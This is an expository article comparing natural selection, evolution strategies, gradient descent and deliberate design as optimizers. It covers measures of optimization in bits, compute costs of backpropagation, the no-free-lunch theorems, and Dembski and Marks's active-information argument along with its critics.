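# Evolution, gradient descent and designed search compared as optimizers

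## What is being compared, and in what units

Optimization is the search, among a set of possibilities, for those that score well by a given standard. Natural selection searches among genomes, an engineer among designs, and the training of a neural network among settings of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine the network's behavior. Biologists, computer scientists and writers on artificial intelligence have tried to measure, on a single scale, how much one of these processes outperforms another. Each such measurement divides what a search achieved by the resources it used. Both quantities can be expressed in several units, and the choice of units can change which of two searches ranks higher.

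### Four searchers

Natural selection happens without anyone running it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* entry gives the conditions as the biologist Richard Lewontin stated them in 1970: individuals in a population differ, different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and fitness is heritable. Philosophers have found counterexamples showing that these conditions are neither strictly necessary nor sufficient, but they describe the ordinary case. Mutation and recombination supply the variation. The only feedback is the number of descendants each individual leaves, and the only memory is the population itself, in which some genes have become more common.

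Evolutionary algorithms reproduce this cycle in software. In the general scheme in *Evolutionary Computing*, a program starts with random candidates, then repeatedly selects parents by their scores and produces offspring by mutation and recombination. The scores usually come from a fitness function, a rule that a researcher writes and that has no counterpart in nature. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) likens this function to a horse breeder's choice of which animals to mate. It also describes digital worlds without such a rule, where programs either persist or disappear.

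A genetic algorithm keeps a whole population from one round to the next, while an evolution strategy (ES) can keep just a single list of parameters. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) applied this kind of ES to video games and simulated robots. The program makes many copies of the list, adds random noise to each, scores them all, and moves the original by the score-weighted average of the noise.

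Gradient descent also keeps one list of parameters, but the feedback is much richer. The gradient contains a derivative for each parameter, giving the direction and rate at which the score changes as that parameter increases. The method shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that improves the score, then repeats. Some variants, such as Adam, also keep running averages of past gradients. For neural networks, backpropagation computes the gradient, which requires a known derivative for each step in calculating the score from the parameters.

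Deliberate design is the hardest of the four to define. A designer varies drawings, equations and partial plans, and discards most of them before building anything. Feedback comes from calculation and argument as well as trials, and the designer keeps explanations of why earlier attempts failed and can apply them to new problems. Candidates that are close together for a human designer may be far apart for evolution, which varies DNA. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, made this point in the discussion under his 2008 post *Measuring Optimization Power*.

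In mathematics the line between selection and gradient descent is thinner than these descriptions suggest. The geneticist Russell Lande's equation for the change in a population's average traits is

Δz̄ = G ∇ ln W̄,

where z̄ is the list of average traits, W̄ is mean fitness and the matrix G records how much heritable variation exists in each direction. The average moves uphill on log mean fitness, as far as the available variation allows. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) calls this "literally gradient ascent". Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes selection, Newton's method, stochastic gradient descent and Adam as cases of one formula, in which a slope, rescaled by a matrix, combines with a bias term and noise. Frank presents the formula as a partition of change into parts and not as an empirical hypothesis, so it carries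 no information about cost. Cost enters with the way each process obtains the slope. A population measures it by regression across many variants, each of which has to live and reproduce or fail to. Backpropagation reads it off at a single point.

Comparing a genome with a network's weights also assumes that evolution and gradient descent change corresponding things, which is disputed. In *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, a question on the forum LessWrong, CuriousApe11 (2023) objected that natural selection shaped the brain's architecture and learning rules, whereas gradient descent adjusts parameters inside an architecture that people chose. On that view, learning within one lifetime is the closer counterpart of gradient descent. The researcher Steven Byrnes agreed in reply, but noted that Steven Pinker and others give lifetime learning a smaller role.

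### The price of a gradient

An evaluation is one measurement of how good a candidate is. For a neural network, it is a forward pass, in which the layers process data in order and produce a score. The obvious way to get derivatives from evaluations is to change each parameter slightly, one at a time, and measure how the score changes. For d parameters, this takes d + 1 evaluations, and the resulting derivatives are only approximate.

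Backpropagation avoids nearly all of that work. The program runs forward once and stores its intermediate values. Backpropagation then applies the chain rule of calculus backwards from the score, using the derivatives at each layer to compute those at the layer below. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's contributions, calls the result the "cheap gradient principle" and states that computing the whole gradient exactly takes a constant multiple of the work of one evaluation, however many parameters there are. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) puts the constant below 6 and typically between 2 and 3. The drawback is memory use, which in the worst case grows in proportion to the number of operations in the forward run.

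For language models the usual count is simple enough to do by hand. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) puts a forward pass at about 2d operations per token (a token is a word or piece of a word) and the backward pass at about twice that. *CWM* (2025) gives the reason. In the forward pass each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass the program needs derivatives with respect to the weights, in order to change them, and with respect to the layer's inputs, in order to continue to the layer below. The total is 6d, or three forward passes:

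- for a model with a billion parameters, backpropagation takes about 6 billion operations per token;
- nudging the parameters one by one takes about 2 × 10¹⁸.

The factor of 6 is still standard, and *ScAn-Bench* (2026) uses it, but it is a rule of thumb. Epoch AI, a research group, found ratios of backward to forward compute from 1:1 to 3:1, depending on the type of layer, the depth of the network and the number of examples per update. Engineers short of memory often discard the stored values and recompute them, as in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021). That adds another forward pass, so the gradient then takes about as much compute as four evaluations instead of three.

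### Three kinds of bits

For the upper half of the ratio, people often reach for bits, and they use the word for at least three different quantities.

Outcome bits come from Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power*. Rank all possible outcomes by preference, count those at least as good as the one the search reached, and divide by the total. Then

outcome bits = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good).

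*Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives an example in which the second best of eight outcomes counts as 2 bits of optimization, because a quarter of the outcomes are at least as good. Each additional bit halves that fraction.

Suppose a searcher draws 1,000 candidates at random and keeps the best. On average, about one candidate in 1,001 across the whole space is better than the one it kept, so the result scores about 10 outcome bits (2¹⁰ is 1,024). Another 1,000 draws halve that share and add one bit. Reaching 20 bits takes about a million draws, and reaching 30 takes about a billion.

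Now suppose the target is one particular string of 20 binary digits, and the score is the number of correct positions. The searcher scores an arbitrary string, then flips its digits one at a time, keeping each flip that raises the score and undoing each that lowers it. Each flip settles one digit, so every evaluation after the first gains one bit. After 21 evaluations, the searcher has found the only fully correct string out of 1,048,576, a gain of 20 outcome bits. Blind guessing needs about a million tries to do the same.

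Someone who already knew the string could write it down without any evaluations and would also be credited with 20 outcome bits. Acquired information counts only the bits about the target that a search learns from its evaluations, so it is 20 for the searcher who flips digits and zero for the person who already knew the string.

A measure of this kind exists for natural selection. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, compare the distribution of genomes that evolves under selection with the distribution that would arise from mutation and chance alone, and express the divergence between them in bits. If selection fixes n sites in a DNA sequence, each to one of four letters, it has accumulated 2n bits. Sites that selection merely biases towards one letter contribute less, and a single bit can be spread thinly over many of them. (They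 also prove a ceiling on the gain per generation, which depends on population size and variation in fitness.)

The description length of a result is the length of the shortest program that prints it, so it depends only on the result. A reader named Toby, commenting on *Measuring Optimization Power*, showed that it can differ greatly from outcome bits. Suppose the task is to produce 10 million bits in which no two neighbors differ. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success counts as 9,999,999 outcome bits, yet a few lines of code achieve it. Far more files of the same size contain a pleasant song, so producing one counts as fewer outcome bits, but it is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the uniform string is the harder target for a searcher who tries random strings against a black-box tester. It looks trivial to a person because the short program comes to mind easily.

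The reply is sound, but it implies that outcome bits measure how narrow a target is relative to blind sampling, not how hard it is to reach by other means. The opposite case, a long description with no optimization, is just as easy to construct. Ten million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than themselves, but they represent no optimization if nobody preferred that sequence to any other. Likewise, the bits stored in a network's weights describe the network, possibly very wastefully, and don't measure what training achieved.

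Outcome bits also ignore the size of an improvement. The second best of three outcomes gets the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to fix this with numerical utilities, but adding a dreadful outcome that has no chance of occurring changes the resulting measure. The result also depends on which distribution represents "no optimization", and a commenter on the paper thought that choosing it was more or less the whole problem. The formula also leaves out effort. Another of Yudkowsky's readers imagined a machine that gets about one bit for stopping a coin from landing heads, even though it vaporizes the coin and then builds a vast structure around a star to check that the coin is gone.

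### What the search spent

The denominator of the ratio is effort, which is commonly measured in evaluations, operations, sequential steps, elapsed time or generations. An operation is one addition or multiplication. A sequential step is a stage that cannot start until the previous one finishes. If each plant's life counts as one evaluation, a generation of a million annual plants is a million evaluations but only one sequential step and one year. A program that tests a million candidates one after another also performs a million evaluations, but it takes a million sequential steps and perhaps an afternoon.

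Salimans and colleagues reported one experiment in several of these units. Their evolution strategy (ES) matched the final performance of A3C, a gradient-based reinforcement learning method, on most of a set of Atari games, but needed 3 to 10 times as much data. It used roughly a third as much computation per unit of data, because it needs neither backpropagation nor a second network to predict future reward. One hour of ES training used about as much computation in total as the published one-day runs of A3C. After that hour, ES did better than A3C on 23 games and worse on 28.

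The speed came from dividing the evaluations among many workers, which are copies of the program running in parallel. If each worker has the others' random numbers in advance, it needs to send them only its score. With this method, 1,440 workers trained a simulated humanoid to walk in under 10 minutes. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) cites the same advantage for large models, since backpropagation across many devices requires them to exchange whole gradients. Elapsed time therefore depends partly on how many machines someone can afford.

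Counting only evaluations has a different problem, because it can leave out the computation that gradients require. *EvE* (2026) times each backward pass and counts it as the equivalent number of forward passes on the same hardware. Other papers count operations. For language models, ES is often compared with GRPO, a gradient-based reinforcement learning method for fine-tuning, which means further training a model that has already learned from broad data. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts a forward pass, a second forward pass through a reference copy of the model, and a backward pass for each GRPO response. This comes to 8 operations per parameter per token, compared with 2 for ES, so with equal computation ES can use 32 responses for every 8 that GRPO uses.

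The result also depends on when the experimenter stops training. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on chemistry questions. ES had reached 68.1% accuracy after 100 iterations, behind GRPO's 74.9%, but was ahead after 300, at 76.5%.

The choice of unit can reverse a ranking of the same runs. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model with a form of ES and, separately, with GRPO. In each of 300 iterations, the ES run scored 30 perturbed models on 10 prompts each, for a total of 90,000 completions.

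| Unit | ES | GRPO | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions generated in training | 90,000 | 19,200 | GRPO, by a factor of 4.7 |
| Estimated operations | 3.7 × 10¹⁷ | 4.4 × 10¹⁷ | ES, by about 16% |
| Distinct training prompts | 30 | 1,000 | ES, by a factor of 33 |

These figures can't show which method is more efficient, because the two runs used different training data and budgets. The operation counts also leave out the separate language model that scored every completion. That model had 4.7 times as many completions to score for ES, so including its operations could reverse the ranking again, and Latif and colleagues had no comparable running times to check this.

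## Fix the class of problems before ranking optimizers

Which optimizer is better depends on the problems, even after we agree on how to measure the effort each one uses. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves this in the extreme case where every possible problem counts equally: all searches that use only scores perform the same on average. On that average, hill climbing finds high points no faster than random search or a program that always walks downhill.

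### The theorem and its proof

Let X be a finite set of candidates and Y a finite set of scores. A problem is a function f that assigns a score to each candidate, so there are |Y|^|X| problems in all, where the bars stand for the number of members. A search algorithm looks at the candidates it has tried so far, with their scores, and picks one that it has not yet tried. After m evaluations it has produced a list of m scores. The theorem states that for any two algorithms a and b, any m and any list of scores y,

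Σ P(y | f, m, a) = Σ P(y | f, m, b),

where both sums run over all the functions f, and P is the probability that the algorithm produces that list on f. Any measure of success that depends only on the list, such as the best score found, therefore has the same average for both algorithms.

Wolpert and Macready prove this by induction on m. For an algorithm without randomness, a short counting argument gives the same result. Fix a list of scores y₁, …, yₘ. The algorithm picks its first candidate before receiving any scores, so that candidate is the same for every f. Once the first candidate has scored y₁, the algorithm's rule determines the second, and so on, so the list fixes all m candidates. A function produces the list exactly when it gives the first candidate y₁, the second y₂, and so on. Because the candidates are all different, these conditions never conflict, and the function can take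 any values in Y on the other |X| − m candidates. Exactly |Y|^(|X| − m) functions therefore produce the list, whatever the algorithm. A randomized algorithm is equivalent to a random choice among deterministic ones, so its average is the same.

The counting argument works because, among all the functions that match the scores seen so far, every possible score occurs equally often at each untried candidate, so the scores already seen don't help predict the next one.

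The ban on repeats matters when applying the theorem to real searches. Many evolutionary algorithms keep no record of the candidates they have tried and often score the same one twice, so Wolpert and Macready count only distinct evaluations. The same applies to natural selection. Identical twins are two births but only one distinct genome, so the number of births is higher than the number of evaluations the theorem counts. The theorem also doesn't cover running time.

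Two algorithms with equal average performance can also differ in risk. Wolpert and Macready give an example with three candidates and three possible scores, in which one algorithm beats another by a wide margin on one function and never loses to it by that much. Their averages are equal because the second algorithm wins narrowly on many other functions.

### Eight functions

Suppose three candidates, A, B and C, each score 0 or 1, and we count the evaluations a search needs to find a 1. Search 1 always tries A, then B, then C. Search 2 starts with C, then tries A if C scored 0 or B if C scored 1.

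| Scores of A, B, C | Search 1: scores in order | First 1 at | Search 2: scores in order | First 1 at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | never | 000 | never |
| 001 | 001 | 3 | 100 | 1 |
| 010 | 010 | 2 | 001 | 3 |
| 011 | 011 | 2 | 110 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 010 | 2 |
| 101 | 101 | 1 | 101 | 1 |
| 110 | 110 | 1 | 011 | 2 |
| 111 | 111 | 1 | 111 | 1 |

Each search produces all eight possible lists once, but on different functions. On the seven functions that take the value 1 somewhere, each search needs 11 evaluations in total to find a 1, an average of about 1.57 per function.

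If scores never fall from A to B to C, only 000, 001, 011 and 111 remain. On the three that contain a 1, Search 1 needs two evaluations on average and Search 2 needs one. Search 2 does worse on the four functions outside the class, where it needs eight evaluations in total and Search 1 needs five. Researchers call such an advantage within a class a free lunch.

### Which classes produce a tie

Some smaller classes still give no free lunch. If exactly one candidate scores 1, the possible functions are 001, 010 and 100, and both searches average two evaluations. Unlike the class of rising functions, this class is closed under permutation, which means that shuffling the scores among the candidates always gives a function in the class. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in 2001 that all algorithms tie on a set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation.

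How common are such sets? Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, counted them. A closed set that contains one function must contain every rearrangement of it, so it is a union of blocks, each holding all the functions with the same tally of scores. Three candidates and two scores give four blocks (no 1s, one, two or three), and hence 2⁴ − 1 = 15 nonempty closed sets, out of 2⁸ − 1 = 255 nonempty sets altogether. In general the number of closed sets is

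2^B − 1, with B = (|X| + |Y| − 1 choose |X|).

With eight candidates instead of three, this gives 511 closed sets out of about 10⁷⁷, a share of roughly 4 × 10⁻⁷⁵. (The paper prints a far smaller figure for this case, which does not follow from its own formula.)

The count alone is weak evidence about practice, since nobody draws a class of problems at random from all possible sets. Igel and Toussaint raise this objection and answer it. In most real problems, some candidates are neighbors, such as those that differ by one mutation, and the scores of neighbors can differ only by a limited amount. Suppose the scores of the function with the widest range in the class are shuffled so that the highest and lowest land on neighbors. If the difference between them exceeds the limit, the shuffled function is outside the class, so the class is not closed. A class with a limit on the number of local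 optima is also not closed if shuffling can produce more optima than the limit allows.

To justify choosing an algorithm, someone has to know what structure the problems have and pick an algorithm that exploits it. Wolpert and Macready pointed out early on that the mere existence of structure doesn't favor any particular algorithm, because the algorithms tie again when averaged over all the ways problems might be structured. Researchers often conclude that they can set the theorems aside, a view stated in the title of *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019). They are right that the tie need not hold for structured problems, but they still need to know the structure to choose well. In the example above, the reason to choose Search 2 is that the scores never fall from A to C, and knowing only that the scores have a pattern wouldn't be enough.

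Whether optimizers tie depends on how likely each function is, as well as on which functions are in the class. Optimizers still tie under unequal probabilities if each function is exactly as likely as its rearrangements. In one example from Wolpert and Macready, every candidate's score is drawn independently from the same distribution, however skewed. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give necessary and sufficient conditions for a tie under arbitrary distributions.

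### Continuous domains and coevolution

The 1997 theorem assumes a finite set of candidates, which covers anything that a digital computer stores at fixed precision. For real-valued parameters, Anne Auger and Olivier Teytaud concluded in 2010 that no such theorem holds. Alabert, Berti and colleagues (2015), in *No-Free-Lunch theorems in the continuum*, found two exceptions, which the earlier paper's technical assumptions had excluded. The first is a function whose value at each point is a separate draw from one distribution, so that even the closest neighbors are unrelated. The second is a function with the same random value everywhere. (They also report a gap in the earlier proof, although they accept the theorem.)

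If the random functions are measurable (a mild regularity condition) and their values have finite variance, all algorithms tie only when the functions are constant. Constant functions need no search, so this exception matters little in practice. The result rules out a universal tie, but which algorithm is better still depends on the distribution of functions someone assumes.

A free lunch of another kind appears in self-play, where a program practices against opponents and then enters one strategy, its champion, in a contest. Wolpert and Macready's 2005 paper *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* works through a game with two moves, two possible replies to each and payoffs of ½ or 1, which makes 16 possible payoff tables. A move is worth the lower of its two payoffs. Suppose practice has tested each move against one reply, and the first move earned ½ while the second earned 1. The first move is then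 worth exactly ½, the lowest possible payoff. The second move's untested reply is equally likely to yield ½ or 1, so its expected worth is ¾. Averaged over all 16 tables, a program that enters the more promising move therefore does better than one that enters the less promising move.

This is consistent with the earlier theorem, which covers measures of success that depend only on the scores a search has already recorded. A champion's worth also depends on replies that were never tested.

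Wolpert and Macready add that optimizers again tie on average in biological coevolution, which has no champion or final contest, if populations never revisit an earlier combination of strategies and frequencies. That result has little bearing on how well natural selection works, because it averages over every conceivable rule by which strategies might affect later numbers, including rules under which a strategy's past success is unrelated to its future success.

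### The argument from simplicity

Continuity is one assumption that breaks the tie. A more ambitious proposal is that nearly every kind of real problem shares one property, simplicity, so one method can do well on most of them. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues make this case for supervised learning, in which a program learns to predict labels from examples.

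Kolmogorov complexity measures the simplicity of data by the length of the shortest program that outputs it in some fixed programming language. Short programs are scarce, so at most a fraction 2^(1 − k) of all strings of a given length have a program k or more bits shorter than themselves. For k = 21, that is about one in a million. An average over all possible datasets is therefore almost entirely an average over patternless ones.

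Goldblum and colleagues turn this into a theorem about random labels. Let n be the number of examples, C the number of classes and K(p) the complexity of a classifier p. Cross-entropy, written CE, is the average penalty for giving the correct labels low probability, and pure guessing scores ln C. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier satisfies

CE(p) ≥ ln C − (ln 2 / n) × (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log(1/δ) + c),

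where c is a small constant that depends on the language. A classifier can beat guessing only by about as many bits as its own description contains, which amounts to memorizing. With a million random yes-or-no labels, a classifier that takes 10,000 bits to describe can save only about 0.01 bits per label, out of 1.

Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the real labels of several tabular datasets and two standard image collections far below their raw size, which would be practically impossible with random labels. They also found that networks favor simple patterns even outside the domain they were designed for. Networks built for images did well on tables of click and airline-delay data rearranged as pictures, even though the pictures had no spatial meaning. The language model GPT-3 produced simple number sequences with exponentially higher probability than complex ones,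 and untrained language models had a similar bias.

None of these experiments concerns search, but the argument roughly applies to it. A smooth slope has a short description, and a random shuffle of its scores almost always has a much longer one. A distribution that favors simple functions therefore gives a function and its rearrangements different probabilities, so the tie between optimizers no longer holds. The size of any particular optimizer's advantage is a separate question.

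The replies come mainly from philosophers of science and concern how much the word "simplicity" can justify. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, examines the ideal version of the idea, a predictor that weighs all computable hypotheses and so should eventually learn any computable pattern. He names Goldblum and colleagues among those who bring it into discussions of deep learning. No computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. For any candidate, some program can compute the probabilities it gives to the next digit, 0 or 1, and then output a digit with a probability of at most one half. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never converges on it. The ideal predictor therefore cannot run on any computer, and even its restriction to computable patterns is an assumption about the world.

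*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) makes a related objection to any absolute defense of simplicity: every class of hypotheses does badly in some situations, and the paper finds nothing in the theory that identifies a good class before the data arrive. Measuring simplicity also requires choosing a programming language. Someone could design a language in which a particular scrambled function is a single command, and that function would then count as simple. The choice of language is therefore part of the bias, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) puts it.

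These objections defeat the claim that a preference for simplicity is valid everywhere. They weaken much less the empirical claim that the data people collect and the networks they train happen to share a bias toward simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues support that claim with experiments rather than a principle of reason. A comparison of optimizers requires only that the empirical claim hold for the problems in the comparison.

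### Why gradient descent mostly escapes the theorem

The algorithms in the 1997 theorem receive one score per evaluation, while gradient descent also receives derivatives. Wolpert and Macready exclude methods that use this kind of extra information about the problem. Their example is branch and bound, which uses the costs of partial solutions to discard whole groups of candidates at once.

Extra information alone would not break the tie. Suppose each evaluation also revealed the scores of the neighboring candidates, a rough equivalent of a gradient on a finite set. If all functions were equally likely, those scores would not help predict the score of any candidate farther away. The search would only have gained extra evaluations, and counting them would restore the tie. A gradient is useful because the functions also have structure, so a downhill direction usually stays downhill for at least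 a short step. Differentiability already implies some of this structure, since a function that jumps arbitrarily between neighboring points has no derivatives.

So the theorem gives no reason to expect evolution and gradient descent to train networks equally well, or to expect gradient descent to win everywhere. On a score that is flat except at one isolated peak, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, so it can't guide the search. Training also departs from the theorem because each step usually scores the network on a different sample of data, so the same parameters can get different scores. In the preprint of their paper on the continuum, Alabert, Caballero and colleagues (2014) list such noisy functions as an open case, since a search may have good reason to try the same point twice. An organism's number of offspring is noisy in the same sense.

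### What a ranking has to state

Anyone claiming that one optimizer outperforms another has to state the class of problems, the information each optimizer receives, and how their work is measured. In *Upper and Lower Bounds for Randomized Search Heuristics in Black-Box Optimization*, Droste, Jansen and Wegener (2003) study searches that are given the class of problems but can learn about the particular problem only by scoring candidate solutions. Their examples show how much each of these choices matters.

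The difficulty of finding the shortest routes from a starting point to every other point in a network depends on what information the search receives. If it has the distances, standard algorithms solve the problem quickly. If the distances are hidden, the search might propose a complete set of routes and receive only their total length. In the worst case, only one set has a finite total, so the search can do essentially no better than guess. If the feedback instead gives the length of the route to each point separately, the number of proposals needed grows only in proportion to the number of points.

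Counting only evaluations can mislead just as badly. Suppose a search must find the largest group of people in a network who all know one another. It may propose any group, and it learns the group's size if everyone in it is acquainted and zero otherwise. The search can test every pair, reconstruct the whole network and then compute the largest group from it. For 100 people this takes 4,951 evaluations, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ possible groups, so the method would rank near the top by evaluations alone. But the final computation takes more than polynomial time unless P = NP, so Droste and colleagues do not regard the method as efficient.

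Many published comparisons state the information and resources used but define the class of problems only by listing test problems. For example, Salimans and colleagues found that their evolution strategy matched A3C on a set of Atari games. Extending that result to other tasks would require identifying what those games have in common that suits an evolution strategy. Alabert and colleagues ask for this kind of analysis whenever a benchmark is the evidence for a new search algorithm.

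## Count the information a search is given in advance

An optimizer that suits its class of problems starts ahead of blind guessing. *Conservation of Information in Search* (Dembski and Marks, 2009) proposed a way to measure this head start in bits. William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher, and Robert Marks, an electrical engineer, advocate intelligent design, the view that living things show signs of having an intelligent maker. They use the measure to argue that natural selection cannot create the information in organisms, but the measure doesn't depend on that argument.

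### Three measures and a lock

Let p be the chance that blind search finds the target and q the chance that the search under study finds it. Blind search draws candidates uniformly at random. Dembski and Marks then define three quantities:

- endogenous information, −log₂ p, is the difficulty of the problem for blind search;
- exogenous information, −log₂ q, is the difficulty that remains for the search under study;
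- active information, log₂(q/p), is the difference between them.

The first example is a lock with five wheels of ten digits each and a thief who has time for eight tries. Without a hint, the thief succeeds with probability 8 in 100,000. This is a difficulty of 13.6 bits, called the endogenous information. If the thief knows that every digit is even, only 3,125 combinations remain and the difficulty falls to 8.6 bits. The hint supplies 5 bits of active information because it shrinks the space by a factor of 32. If the hint is false and the digits are all odd, a thief who follows it can never open the lock, and the active information is minus infinity.

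Both searches in this example get eight tries. If the baseline is a single blind guess instead, the extra tries also count as active information. Anyone who reports a figure for active information therefore has to say how many tries each search had.

### The weasel

The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote a small program to show how selection that accumulates small improvements differs from pure chance. Its target is METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, a line from *Hamlet* with 28 characters, each one of 27 symbols (26 letters and the space). There are 27²⁸ possible strings, about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰, so the endogenous information is 28 × log₂ 27, about 133 bits. The program starts with a random string, makes copies with occasional errors, keeps the copy that matches the target in the most positions, and repeats.

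Felsenstein (2009), in *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else*, estimates that one version of the program takes about 728 tries, compared with 10⁴⁰ for blind search. He gets 124 bits of active information from the logarithm of the ratio of these numbers. The definition above instead uses a ratio of success chances, which depends on when the search stops.

Dembski and Marks give a formula for the chances in a variant that locks each correct letter in place and redraws the rest. After Q tries it has found the whole phrase with probability

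q = (1 − (26/27)^Q)²⁸.

With 100 tries, the search has about a 52% chance of success, while 100 blind guesses have a chance of 8 × 10⁻³⁹. The active information is about 126 bits, which leaves less than one bit of difficulty.

Dawkins's program does not lock correct letters in place. Branch, in *Weaseling It Right At Last*, points to a sample run in which a correct A turns into an incorrect I one generation later, and adds that little of substance depends on whether letters lock. But locking requires information about which letters are correct, whereas Dawkins's program needs only information about which copy is closest to the target.

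In either version, the bits come from the scoring function, which contains the phrase the programmer typed in. If it scored the complete phrase 1 and everything else 0, the same copying and selecting would do no better than blind search. If the scoring function counts as part of the program, the program was given all 133 bits at the start; otherwise, it started with none of them and acquired them all through evaluations.

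### Information per query

Two programs with the same scorer can need very different numbers of queries (evaluations) to succeed, so Dembski and Marks also divide the endogenous information by the number of queries a search needs. For a target of 100 binary digits, a program that flips one random digit at a time and keeps only improvements gains about 0.19 bits per query, even if every digit is wrong at the start. Another program makes two copies per generation, changes each digit with a probability of 1 in 20,000, and keeps the better copy. It gains only about 0.0022 bits per query, because digits change so rarely that nearly every copy is identical to its parent.

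Winston Ewert, George Montañez, Dembski and Marks extended this analysis to the kind of scorer the weasel uses, which they call a Hamming oracle because it reports the number of wrong positions. According to the abstract in Dembski's *New Peer-Reviewed ID Paper* (2010), blind search did worst, and evolutionary algorithms did better but extracted information rather inefficiently. An algorithm that first works out how often each letter occurs did better still. A guess of 28 A's, for instance, reveals how many A's the phrase contains. According to *A Vivisection of the EV Computer Organism* (2010), this algorithm could outperform standard evolutionary search by more than a factor of ten.

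A reader commenting on Dembski's post supplied a formula for the simplest evolutionary version, which changes one letter per try and keeps the change only if it helps. Starting with k wrong letters, it needs on average

28 × 26 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k)

queries. A random start typically gets one letter right, so k is 27 and the answer is about 2,830 queries, or 0.047 bits per query.

Active information depends on how well a search algorithm uses knowledge about the problem as well as how much of that knowledge someone built in, though people often describe it as only the amount built in. The letter-counting program and the one-letter mutator have the same scorer, but the letter-counting program is far more likely to have finished after 200 queries. Its advantage is narrow because it relies on the score being a count of matching letters.

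### The conservation theorems

Since a good search needs active information, someone might try to find one by searching among possible searches. Dembski and Marks (2010) prove in *The Search for a Search* that, under certain assumptions, finding a good search this way is at least as hard as the original problem.

If each search is represented by a probability distribution over the candidates it might return, and all such distributions are treated as equally likely, then every candidate comes up equally often on average. A search picked at random therefore succeeds with the same probability p as a blind guess. At most a fraction p/q of all searches can have a success chance of q or more, because otherwise the average would exceed p. Finding one of these searches blindly takes at least log₂(q/p) bits of information, which equals the active information that a search with success chance q supplies.

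The paper's main result is much stronger. Suppose there are K candidates and a single target. The share of distributions that give the target a probability of at least q is

(1 − q)^(K − 1).

With three candidates, each probability distribution is a point in a triangle, and each corner puts all the probability on one candidate. The distributions that give the first candidate a probability of at least ½ form a smaller triangle with half the side length and a quarter of the area. With a million candidates, the difficulty of blind search is 20 bits. A search with a 1% chance of success has about 13 bits of active information, but the difficulty of finding such a search blindly is about 14,500 bits. If blind search succeeds with probability p and the better search with probability q, the difficulty of finding the better search grows exponentially with its active information when p is much smaller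 than q and q is much smaller than 1.

These numbers follow from treating all distributions as equally likely, which means that almost all searches do little better than blind guessing. When K is large, the chance that a randomly drawn search does at least r times as well as blind guessing is about e^(−r), so only about one search in 22,000 does at least ten times as well. Dembski and Marks justify uniform distributions by Bernoulli's principle of insufficient reason, under which one must treat all possibilities as equally probable in the absence of prior knowledge. The theorem depends on that assumption holding for whatever process actually produces searches.

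Marks and Dembski also remark that, if nothing is known about the target, any non-uniform search performs worse on average than random search. *On a Remark by Robert J. Marks and William A. Dembski* (2012) describes this as surprising, since the no-free-lunch theorems suggest that the two should perform equally well. The difference comes from averaging active information, which is the logarithm of a search's success probability relative to blind search. Suppose there are four equally likely targets, and a search returns the first with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/6. Its active information is +1 bit for the first target and −0.58 bits for each of the others. The average is −0.19 bits, even though the search succeeds a quarter of the time on average, as often as blind search.

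### From the theorems to a designer

Dembski and Marks argue that evolution cannot create information from scratch. Their claim is in one respect more modest than many readers expect. In a passage quoted in *No Evo Challenge from Dembski*, they say they are not challenging common descent, gradual change, or even the idea that natural selection may be the principal mechanism of evolution. But if selection finds organisms far faster than blind search would, they argue, the information must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from an earlier process that needed information too. The Panda's Thumb's *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* (2015) quotes Marks's conclusion that this regress points to "an ultimate information source qua intelligent designer." Dembski developed the argument further in a 2025 monograph, which he announced in *Nature's Missing Law of Information*, and in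 January 2026 he applied it to the origins of life on the podcast ID the Future, in *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins* (2026).

In *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems* (2006), the mathematician Olle Häggström answered an earlier book in which Dembski applied the no-free-lunch theorem to evolution. Dembski thereby assumed a uniform distribution, in which all assignments of fitness to genomes are equally likely. Under that assumption, Häggström points out, changing one letter of a healthy organism's DNA would be as bad as assembling a whole new genome at random, which would almost certainly produce no organism at all. Given the human mutation rate, nobody would be alive. In real organisms, most single-letter changes leave fitness high, so similar genomes tend to have similar fitness. Häggström sees nothing mysterious in this, because similar causes usually have similar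 effects. He adds that uniform distributions have no special status as models of nature and are rarely good ones.

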